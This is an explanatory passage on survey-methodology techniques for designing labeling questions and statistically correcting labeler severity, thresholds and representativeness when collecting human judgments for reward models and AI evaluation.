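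Rose (2013), in *Interpreting discrete choice models based on best-worst data*, argues that researchers should expect best and worst choices to reveal different preferences because one question is framed positively and the other negatively. He reports that every earlier study that tested for a difference found one, and recommends pooling the two kinds of choice only if a test shows that the preferences match. *Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?* reports that 114 of 119 studies in agricultural and environmental economics assumed consistency without checking. Its case study suggests that inconsistency may affect only some respondents.

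Developers should at least store the "best" and "worst" counts separately. If they keep only the difference, an answer that people pick as the best in 40% of its sets and the worst in another 40% scores zero, the same as an answer nobody ever picks. An enriched answer with great strengths and serious flaws might often be picked as both, while a bland answer might never be picked. Mixed picks could also come from labelers who disagree with each other, so they are a reason to investigate rather than proof of an asymmetry.

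### Declining to answer, and random order

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether options such as "cannot judge" record a real lack of opinion or just give people an easy way to avoid forming one.

The little evidence from labeling is reassuring. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered half the labelers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change, so the option did almost no harm but can't have prevented many guesses. In another study, labelers marked themselves uncertain more often for some genres of text, and the trained model also struggled with those genres. Their uncertainty therefore helped show where the model was likely to fail.

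Letting labelers decline to judge a pair could cost more for difficult comparisons. If 20% of labelers decline, the developer needs 25% more labelers to get the same number of verdicts. The remaining verdicts may also come from people who are more confident but no better informed.

Extra questions can make the problem worse. For example, a form that asks for an explanation only after "A is better" would encourage labelers to save time by choosing "cannot judge". Asking for one short reason after every option removes that incentive.

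Position bias needs a different remedy, which is to randomize the order of the items. In *Position Bias in Best-Worst Scaling Surveys*, Campbell and Erdem (2015) asked people which institutions they trusted for information about nanotechnology in food. About half the respondents used an item's position in the list as a cue, so best-worst scaling needs randomization as much as other formats do.

Random ordering conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm picks whichever item would be most useful for training the model next. This puts the items in a systematic order, and Eckman and colleagues know of no research that accounts for both an item's usefulness for training and order effects.

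### Testing the question before using it

Survey researchers often spend weeks or months revising a questionnaire. In cognitive interviews, they have people answer draft questions while thinking aloud or explaining how they understand the words. They then give the questionnaire to a small group and check response times and the number of "don't know" answers.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists interviews with labelers as one way to find those who consistently read a word like "helpful" in their own way. Repeating questions can't reveal this, but an interviewer can ask labelers what they thought the word meant.

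The interviewer's questions can produce acquiescence, though. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, analyzed 67 interviews about a draft health questionnaire. One question was about whether people should be judged by their own actions or their families'. Interviewers asked some respondents, "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" and asked others who they had pictured doing the judging. The researchers had chosen interpretations they considered unlikely. Respondents who heard an interpretation from the interviewer confirmed it over five times as often as the others volunteered it.

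Acquiescence, the tendency to agree, may not explain the whole difference, because recognizing an idea is also easier than recalling it. But acquiescence is a good reason to ask labelers "What did you take 'helpful' to mean?" instead of "Did you take 'helpful' to mean accurate?"

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend wording that an eighth grader could read, with definitions inside the question, because people seldom open links or hover over terms. Three questions on InstructGPT's labeling form hid information behind links or hover text. The researchers also warn that examples can narrow a judgment, so labelers may overlook unusual faults if guidelines list only common ones. Prompts asking people to slow down have worked in surveys without making them quit, and might work on labelers who click too quickly.

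*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives similar advice but allows a tenth-grade reading level. They recommend running a pilot with a few labelers, using several labelers per item, and recording how long each judgment takes and how often labelers revise it. They say machine learning still lacks standard ways to pretest labeling forms and report how labels were collected. They contrast the common practice of giving labelers a PDF and having them start immediately with a process in which labelers first pass a test and can report unclear instructions early.

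Most of this advice rests on evidence from surveys. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether simpler wording improves labels. Their main direct evidence is the hate speech experiment with five layouts, which two of them helped run. It didn't test the effects of pretesting, reading level or definitions.

### Redesigning a labeling screen

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write an email to a landlord about a heater that has been broken for a week. Reply A is short and polite but sets no deadline. Reply B asks for a repair by Friday and threatens to withhold the rent.

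The original screen labels reply A "new model" and reply B "old model". The question is, "Do you agree that Reply A is more helpful and appropriate?" The options are "yes" and "no", and the definition of "helpful" is behind a link. The developer could improve this screen.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Ask about usefulness and risk separately | B may be more useful and also riskier, and one answer can't record both |
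| Replace "Do you agree...?" with "Which email is more likely to get the heater fixed?" | Labelers have no statement to agree with, and the question itself defines usefulness |
| Offer "A much more likely", "A slightly", "about equal", "B slightly" and "B much more likely" | Each side has the same number of options, and a tie doesn't force a guess |
| Ask "Which email is more likely to cause the tenant trouble?" with matching options | Labelers can report the danger in B's threat without changing their verdict on its usefulness |
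| Before the comparison, show each email alone and ask whether the tenant should send it as it is, make small changes, rewrite it or discard it | The comparison can't show whether either email is good enough, and a weak rival could make the other email look better |
| Add "I can't judge", and ask for a one-line reason after every option in the comparison | Many labelers won't know whether withholding rent is legal, and declining shouldn't save them time |
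| Hide the models' names, randomize the order and position of the emails, and record both | Expectations about the new model and habits of reading shouldn't favor one email |

The developer would then interview a few labelers with open questions. Some might take "get the heater fixed" to mean getting it fixed quickly, and others might take it to mean getting it fixed without a quarrel. If so, the developer would need to revise the question again before the pilot.

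The pilot could test the new wording with a split ballot, asking half the labelers which email is more likely to get the heater fixed and the other half which is less likely. Suppose 200 labelers answer each version. 58% pick A as more likely, and 47% pick B as less likely, which counts as favoring A. Chance would produce a gap of 11 points or more only about 3% of the time, so the wording probably matters for this pair.

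The verdicts on the separate emails can help explain the gap. Labelers gave these verdicts before they saw either version of the comparison, so the two groups should have similar opinions of each email. If they do, the gap comes from how people turned those opinions into a choice. If most labelers said B needs rewriting, the developer knows the threat is a serious fault, even if labelers split almost evenly on which email is more useful.

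The redesigned screen asks four questions and requests two short reasons, while the original asked one question. A developer who can't collect this much for every pair could use the full screen on a random tenth of them and ask only the two comparison questions about the rest. The developer could still use that tenth to estimate how often the winning email is one that labelers would send.

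## Correcting judgments after they are collected

A developer who has already collected a million judgments can still estimate how lenient each labeler was and adjust for it, though it is too late to reword the question. Approvals and ratings need this adjustment, but comparisons don't, because a labeler's leniency applies to both answers and cancels out. To estimate leniency, the developer needs a record of who judged each answer and enough answers that were judged by several people.

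### Shared anchor items

The simplest way to get common judgments is to have every labeler judge the same anchor items along with their own new answers. Suppose the group as a whole approves 73% of the anchors and one labeler approves 88%. On the logistic scale, that labeler's leniency is

log(88/12) − log(73/27) = 1.99 − 0.99 = 1.00

If the same labeler approves 73% of a batch of new answers, subtracting their leniency leaves log-odds of about zero, so a typical labeler would probably have approved half the batch.

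This calculation assumes that the labeler is as good as the others at telling good answers from bad ones (equal discrimination). Someone who clicks at random and approves half of the anchors will look one logit too strict. The correction then raises that person's approval rate to 73% for every batch, even one that the other labelers would reject almost entirely.

It also assumes that each labeler's leniency stays the same. But labelers who recognize the anchors may judge them more carefully than other items, and labelers may become stricter or more lenient during a long session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that statistical models of raters usually assume a rater is equally severe toward everyone they rate, regardless of the order in which they see them. Newer models relax these assumptions but need more data because they have more quantities to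 estimate.

Even the simple correction needs a fair number of anchors. If the 88% comes from 22 approvals out of 25, the margin of error on the labeler's leniency is about 1.2 logits, which is larger than the correction. With 100 anchors, it is about 0.6 logits. A cautious developer would therefore shrink each estimate toward the group average, and more so for labelers who have judged fewer anchors.

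The calculation is exact only if all the anchors are about equally good. Suppose half of them have a quality of 3 and the other half a quality of −1. A typical labeler with a threshold of 0 approves 61% of the anchors, and a lenient labeler with a threshold of −1 approves 74%. The formula gives a leniency of 0.6 instead of 1 because both labelers approve nearly all the good anchors, so those anchors show little of the difference between the labelers. To avoid this error, the developer has to estimate the quality of each answer separately.

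### Item response models

Item response theory does this. Psychologists developed it for exams, where it estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of results. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, adds the severity of each examiner. For labeling, it could take the form

log[P(score k) ÷ P(score k − 1)] = r − δ − ρ − φ − τₖ

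where r is the answer's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion (such as accuracy or politeness), ρ is the labeler's severity and τₖ is the difficulty of moving up from a score of k − 1 to k. The standard model has no φ, but a developer could add it to represent the strictness of the format. With only two scores, yes and no, this becomes the threshold model for single answers, with δ, ρ, φ and τ adding up to the threshold.

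To estimate φ, the developer needs judgments in both formats on the same answers, with each labeler randomly assigned to one format. If 38% of one group approve an answer and 62% of the other group decline to reject it, the approval question is stricter by 0.98 in log-odds.

A single φ works only if the format affects every judge in the same way. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for AI judges in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. Seven language models labeled the 3,000 tweets from the earlier hate-speech experiment under 12 task designs. Showing six tweets at once instead of one raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. A correction estimated on one AI judge could therefore make another's labels worse. The designs also shifted the AI judges' totals more than the five layouts had shifted people's; the standard deviation was nearly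 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 for people. φ also cannot correct for a question that changes how much weight people give to good and bad features, because that changes the order of the answers as well as their level.

Labeler severity is easier to correct. In the earlier example of pooled approvals, half the labelers had a threshold of 2 and half had a threshold of −2, and pooling them shrank the log-odds gap between two answers from 1 to 0.45. The strict half approve answer A 27% of the time and answer B 12% of the time, while the lenient half approve them 95% and 88% of the time. The gap within each half is still 1, so a model with a separate term for each labeler would recover it in full.

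Rating scales may need more than one term per labeler, because some people avoid the ends of the scale. The graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, can give each labeler a separate cutoff for every score:

P(score k or higher) = σ(a × (r − tₖ))

The parameter a measures how sharply a labeler distinguishes between answers, so the model doesn't need to assume that all labelers do this equally well. Suppose a is 1 for two labelers using a five-point scale, but the first tends to give a 5 when quality passes about 2 and the second only when it passes about 4. For an answer with a quality of 3, the first has a 73% chance of giving a 5 and the second has a 27% chance. A 5 from the second labeler is therefore stronger evidence of quality, which an average of raw scores ignores.

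Some evidence suggests that treating scores as ordered categories helps with learning rewards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces R4, which learns a reward function from the order of ratings. In a study where people rated robots' performance, R4 consistently outperformed an earlier rating-based method, although the participants varied a lot. But R4 isn't a graded response model, and the comparison didn't test a correction for each person's severity.

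### A common scale for hate speech

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest worked example, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of 50,070 social media comments. The 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers answered ten questions about each comment they rated, on topics such as respect, insult, dehumanization and support for violence, rather than only whether it was hate speech. A many-facet Rasch model combined the answers into one score, on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

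The model can separate severity from quality only if the labelers' work overlaps. If one group judges the first half of the answers and another group the second half, higher scores in the first half could mean better answers or more lenient labelers. Kennedy and colleagues gave each worker 26 comments. Six came from a shared reference set chosen to cover the whole scale. The other 20 were new, and about three other workers also judged each one. This linked all 11,143 workers in a single network, although most pairs of workers had no comment in common.

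The estimated reliability was 94% for both the comments' scores and the workers' severity. Kennedy and colleagues also point out that agreement between labelers is the wrong test of such data, because a strict labeler and a lenient one should give the same comment different scores. The test should be whether each labeler applies their own standard consistently.

They then trained a language model to predict the scores from the text, which makes it similar to a reward model. They also gave it each labeler's estimated severity, so it could learn how a strict or lenient person would answer. The best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the Rasch scores, but a simpler model that predicted the score directly did almost as well. The main comparison measured every model against scores already corrected for severity, so it doesn't show whether correcting the labels produced a better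 model than leaving them alone.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the corpus to check whether severity is constant. They had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the same questions, and placed the models on the scale set by people's answers. All nine labeled comments as hateful more readily than the median person. A developer might therefore subtract a constant from each model's judgments.

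Correcting each model's judgments for a single overall severity would improve some and make others worse. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanized people or supported violence or genocide. Their severity also depended on the target of the comment. All nine had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 differed significantly from what a single severity would predict. Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the severity of four models, all among the less capable.

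Correction can also change an evaluation. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarizing news. Fifteen people had scored summaries from 19 sources on seven-point scales. Three were consistently lenient and three tended to be strict. One of the strict raters also seemed to stay near the middle of the scale.

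In the raw averages, a model trained to imitate news summaries ranked just above one trained with human feedback. An item response model without terms for the raters reversed their order, and adding those terms changed the rankings further, so rater severity explains only part of the change. The researchers fitted a separate item response model for each source because they could not estimate a combined one, which makes comparisons between sources less reliable. They had no known correct ranking to check the results against, and they didn't train a reward model on the corrected scores.

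### Anchoring vignettes

Anchor items work because all labelers can judge the same answer. In surveys about people's own lives, each respondent judges something different, so in 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate themselves and the imaginary people on the same scale. In one application, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, although only Mexico had competitive elections. But more than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an imaginary man who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Correcting the self-ratings by comparing them with the vignette ratings reversed the order of the two countries.

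Developers could use the method by writing sample answers with known faults. Suppose two labelers both give a new answer a 5 out of 7:

| | Poor sample | Fair sample | Good sample | New answer | Where the new answer falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Between fair and good |
| Second labeler | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | Between poor and fair |

The correction uses only the last column, which doesn't require the steps on the scale to be equal.

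The vignette method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees the same level of quality in a given vignette, apart from random error. In 2011 the health economist Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people in England, who had rated their own memory and mobility and had also taken objective tests. They rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for memory.

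Response consistency is more plausible for labelers than for survey respondents, since labelers judge AI answers in both the vignettes and the real task, while survey respondents judge a stranger and themselves. Vignette equivalence may be harder to achieve. If a sample answer contains a wrong drug dose, a nurse will see a dangerous answer, while someone without medical knowledge may see a good one. The correction would then treat the nurse's knowledge as harsh scoring and raise the nurse's other scores. The evidence for vignettes comes from surveys, and no published reward model appears to have used them.

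### The cost of unknown thresholds

Estimating thresholds well enough to rank answers precisely takes a lot of labelers. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, worked out how many are needed under favorable conditions. In their model, everyone agrees on the order of the items, nobody makes mistakes, and each person gives a thumbs up to every item above their own fixed threshold.

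One person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can only divide the items into two groups. To put two neighboring items in order, the developer needs someone whose threshold for approval falls between them. If the developer knew people's thresholds, n − 1 well-chosen people could rank n items. But the developer doesn't know a new person's threshold before collecting their ratings, and most new people's ratings repeat a division the developer already has.

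Villemaud and colleagues prove that a near-perfect ranking requires a number of people proportional to n². By comparison, sorting the items by asking which of two is better takes on the order of n × log(n) questions. For 100 items whose scores are spread in the same way as people's thresholds, their formula gives

largest remaining error ≈ 2 × 100² ÷ number of people

The error is the sum of how far each item could be from its correct rank. It averages about 20 with 1,000 people and 2 with 10,000, the equivalent of one swapped pair of neighbors. The expected number of people needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, because two of the scores may be so close that almost nobody's threshold falls between them.

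The number of people needed falls in proportion to the number of cutoffs on the scale, so a seven-point scale, which has six cutoffs, needs about a sixth as many people as a yes-or-no question. More people are needed when thresholds cluster at quality levels where there are few items. For example, if most answers from a good chatbot are clearly acceptable, asking "Is this excellent?" would separate more of them than asking "Is this acceptable?"

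The result also suggests that differences in leniency can be useful. In this model, they make a detailed ranking possible. If a developer trained every labeler to use exactly the same standard, their verdicts would only divide the answers into two groups. Real labelers make mistakes and change their minds, so approval rates can reveal some order even then. The proof is about ranking a fixed list, and Villemaud and colleagues did not train a reward model.

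### Combining ratings with comparisons

A developer can also collect both kinds of judgment and fit them together. In SCoRa, a method that Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Benefits of Diversity*, a rating counts as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score is the threshold. For simple yes-or-no choices,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A approved) = σ(r(A) − t)

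The method estimates t along with the scores. In simulations with 100 items chosen at random for judgment, mixing ratings and comparisons was no better than using comparisons alone. Mixing helped when the researchers cared mostly about the best items and used the ratings to decide which items to compare. In one such test, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. With the largest budget, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted toward the best items, was about 0.6 for either kind of judgment alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. All mixtures that spent at least 10% of the budget on each kind did about equally well.

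*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, October 2026) presents a method that chooses questions one at a time, each time picking the rating or comparison that should most reduce uncertainty about which items are among the best few, relative to its cost. The simulations used lists of 10 to 160 items, with thumbs ratings that were right 75% of the time and comparisons that were right 85% of the time. A rating cost 1, a comparison cost 2 or 3, and the budget was 4 per item. The method mostly began with ratings and later switched to comparing the leading candidates.

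They measured how much quality was lost by picking the wrong items:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1.3 to 16 times the loss of the full method |
| Comparisons only, at a cost of 2 | About the same loss as the full method |
| Comparisons only, when the cost rose from 2 to 3 | Loss grew by 57% to 167%, compared with 43% to 88% for the full method |
| Ratings for half the budget, then comparisons | More loss than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29% |

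The method assumes that all evaluators have the same threshold and that the developer knows it. When the simulated evaluators had two different thresholds, the loss changed by between −7% and +3%, which could be chance. This is only weak evidence that differing thresholds are harmless, because each judgment came from a new, randomly drawn evaluator, so strict and lenient verdicts averaged out. When the method assumed the wrong threshold for the whole group, the loss rose by up to 27%. A wrong assumption about accuracy mattered more. When the evaluators were considerably more accurate than assumed, the loss was up to 74% higher than with the correct setting. The method's estimates for a few good items became overconfident, and it began comparing those items before it had rated enough of the others.

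Both studies used simulated judgments and measured how well they recovered the scores or the best items. Neither trained a reward model.

### Fixing the zero point

Ratings reveal the average quality of a whole list, which comparisons can't, but the average doesn't help to pick the best items. Goldberger and Rudi therefore had to stop their method from spending money to learn it. A developer who wants to know whether the best answer is good enough does need the average.

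Suppose 80% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B, so A's score is 1.39 higher. If 38% of labelers approve A, then A is 0.49 below the approval threshold. B must then be 1.88 below it, which predicts that only 13% would approve B. The comparison alone would record A as the chosen answer, but the approvals show that most labelers wouldn't accept either one. If the threshold is set to zero, a positive score means that most labelers would approve the answer.

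If labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, a developer can add a different number to all the scores for each prompt and still match every comparison. Approvals for one answer per prompt would in principle remove this freedom. The developer could then tell whether the best answer about drug doses is better than the worst recipe, as long as labelers applied the same standard to both topics.

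Approvals may be noisier than comparisons. Noise makes the distance to the threshold look smaller than it is, so the model needs a separate precision parameter for each format, as in Goldberger and Rudi's method. Estimating these parameters requires approvals for several answers that labelers have also compared.

The zero point also depends on how the question is worded. If 62% of labelers decline to reject the same answer A, the rejection question puts it 0.49 above zero instead of 0.49 below. No single scale can fit both approvals and comparisons if labelers approve A more often than B but prefer B when they compare the two, as in the earlier example of 100 consistent labelers.

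### Reweighting labelers

Labelers may also differ from the population whose views the developer wants to represent. Survey researchers correct for this by weighting people from underrepresented groups more heavily:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the labelers

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied the idea to training data by duplicating labels. They started from real labels for 3,000 tweets and simulated a population in which half the people were less likely to find a tweet offensive and half were more likely. An unrepresentative pool had six labelers of the first kind and three of the second for each tweet. The formula gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5, so PAIR copied each of the three labels from the second group once.

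They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the tweets. For offensive language, the model trained on unadjusted labels gave less accurate probabilities as the two kinds of labeler disagreed more. The model trained on the duplicated labels did about as well as one trained on a representative pool. The accuracy of yes-or-no predictions hardly differed between the models, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the benefit.

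For hate speech, which was much rarer, the adjustment brought no clear improvement overall, although results were better on the tweets that labelers disagreed about most. The experiment used simulated labelers whose differences depended entirely on their group. With real labelers, weighting helps only if the characteristics it uses are related to the judgments. Duplicating labels adds no new opinions, and with these weights, nine labels are about as informative as eight equally weighted ones.

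Reweighting can't remove a bias that all labelers share. Suppose 50% of one group and 70% of the other group would approve an answer, and the groups are equally large in the population, so the true approval rate is 60%. The table shows what happens if two thirds of the labelers come from the first group, and if the wording of the question lowers approval by ten percentage points in both groups.

| | First group | Second group | Unweighted | Weighted |
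|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 50% | 70% | 57% | 60% |
| Biased wording | 40% | 60% | 47% | 50% |

Weighting corrects the mix of people in both rows but does not remove the ten-point effect of the wording. The developer would need a split ballot to measure that effect. Anchor items have the same limit when everyone judges them under the same question, because they show how each labeler differs from the group but not whether the whole group is too strict.

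PAIR improved a trained classifier, which most of these methods haven't been shown to do. But neither PAIR, nor correcting thumbs ratings for who chooses to give them, nor filtering out inconsistent labelers has been shown to improve a reward model.

### When the correction removes an opinion

All these models need a rule for separating a labeler's habits from their opinions, and the usual rule is to treat a constant difference from the group as a habit. This is reasonable when the developer only wants to rank answers, because subtracting a constant from all of one person's judgments doesn't change how that person ranks the answers.

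Correcting for labelers' severity is harder to defend when they are judging what a chatbot should be allowed to do. Suppose labelers judge whether answers about extreme fasting are acceptable, and those who have had an eating disorder reject most of them. A Rasch model would estimate that these labelers are severe and adjust their verdicts toward the group's standard. But their severity is their opinion about what is acceptable, and they may hold it because they know more about the danger. The corrected figure estimates what an average labeler would say, and the developer still has to decide whether to rely on the average labeler's judgment.

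People who are strict on only one topic may have an average severity close to normal, so their disagreement appears in the model as a poor fit. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, among other checks, to remove workers who seemed to have provided poor labels. This catches people who click carelessly, but it could also remove someone with an unusual and consistent view. Sachdeva and Boudol describe the principle behind Rasch models differently, saying that researchers should investigate a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured.

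Other models keep the disagreement. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues criticize the usual search for consensus because it treats disagreement as error, and they use an item response model that allows for several viewpoints. A developer could then report that one group finds an answer acceptable and another doesn't, instead of giving it a middling score that matches neither group's view. But someone would still have to choose how a single chatbot should respond to both groups.

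Showing raters some items more than once can help distinguish a minority view from carelessness, because careless verdicts change while settled opinions mostly stay the same.
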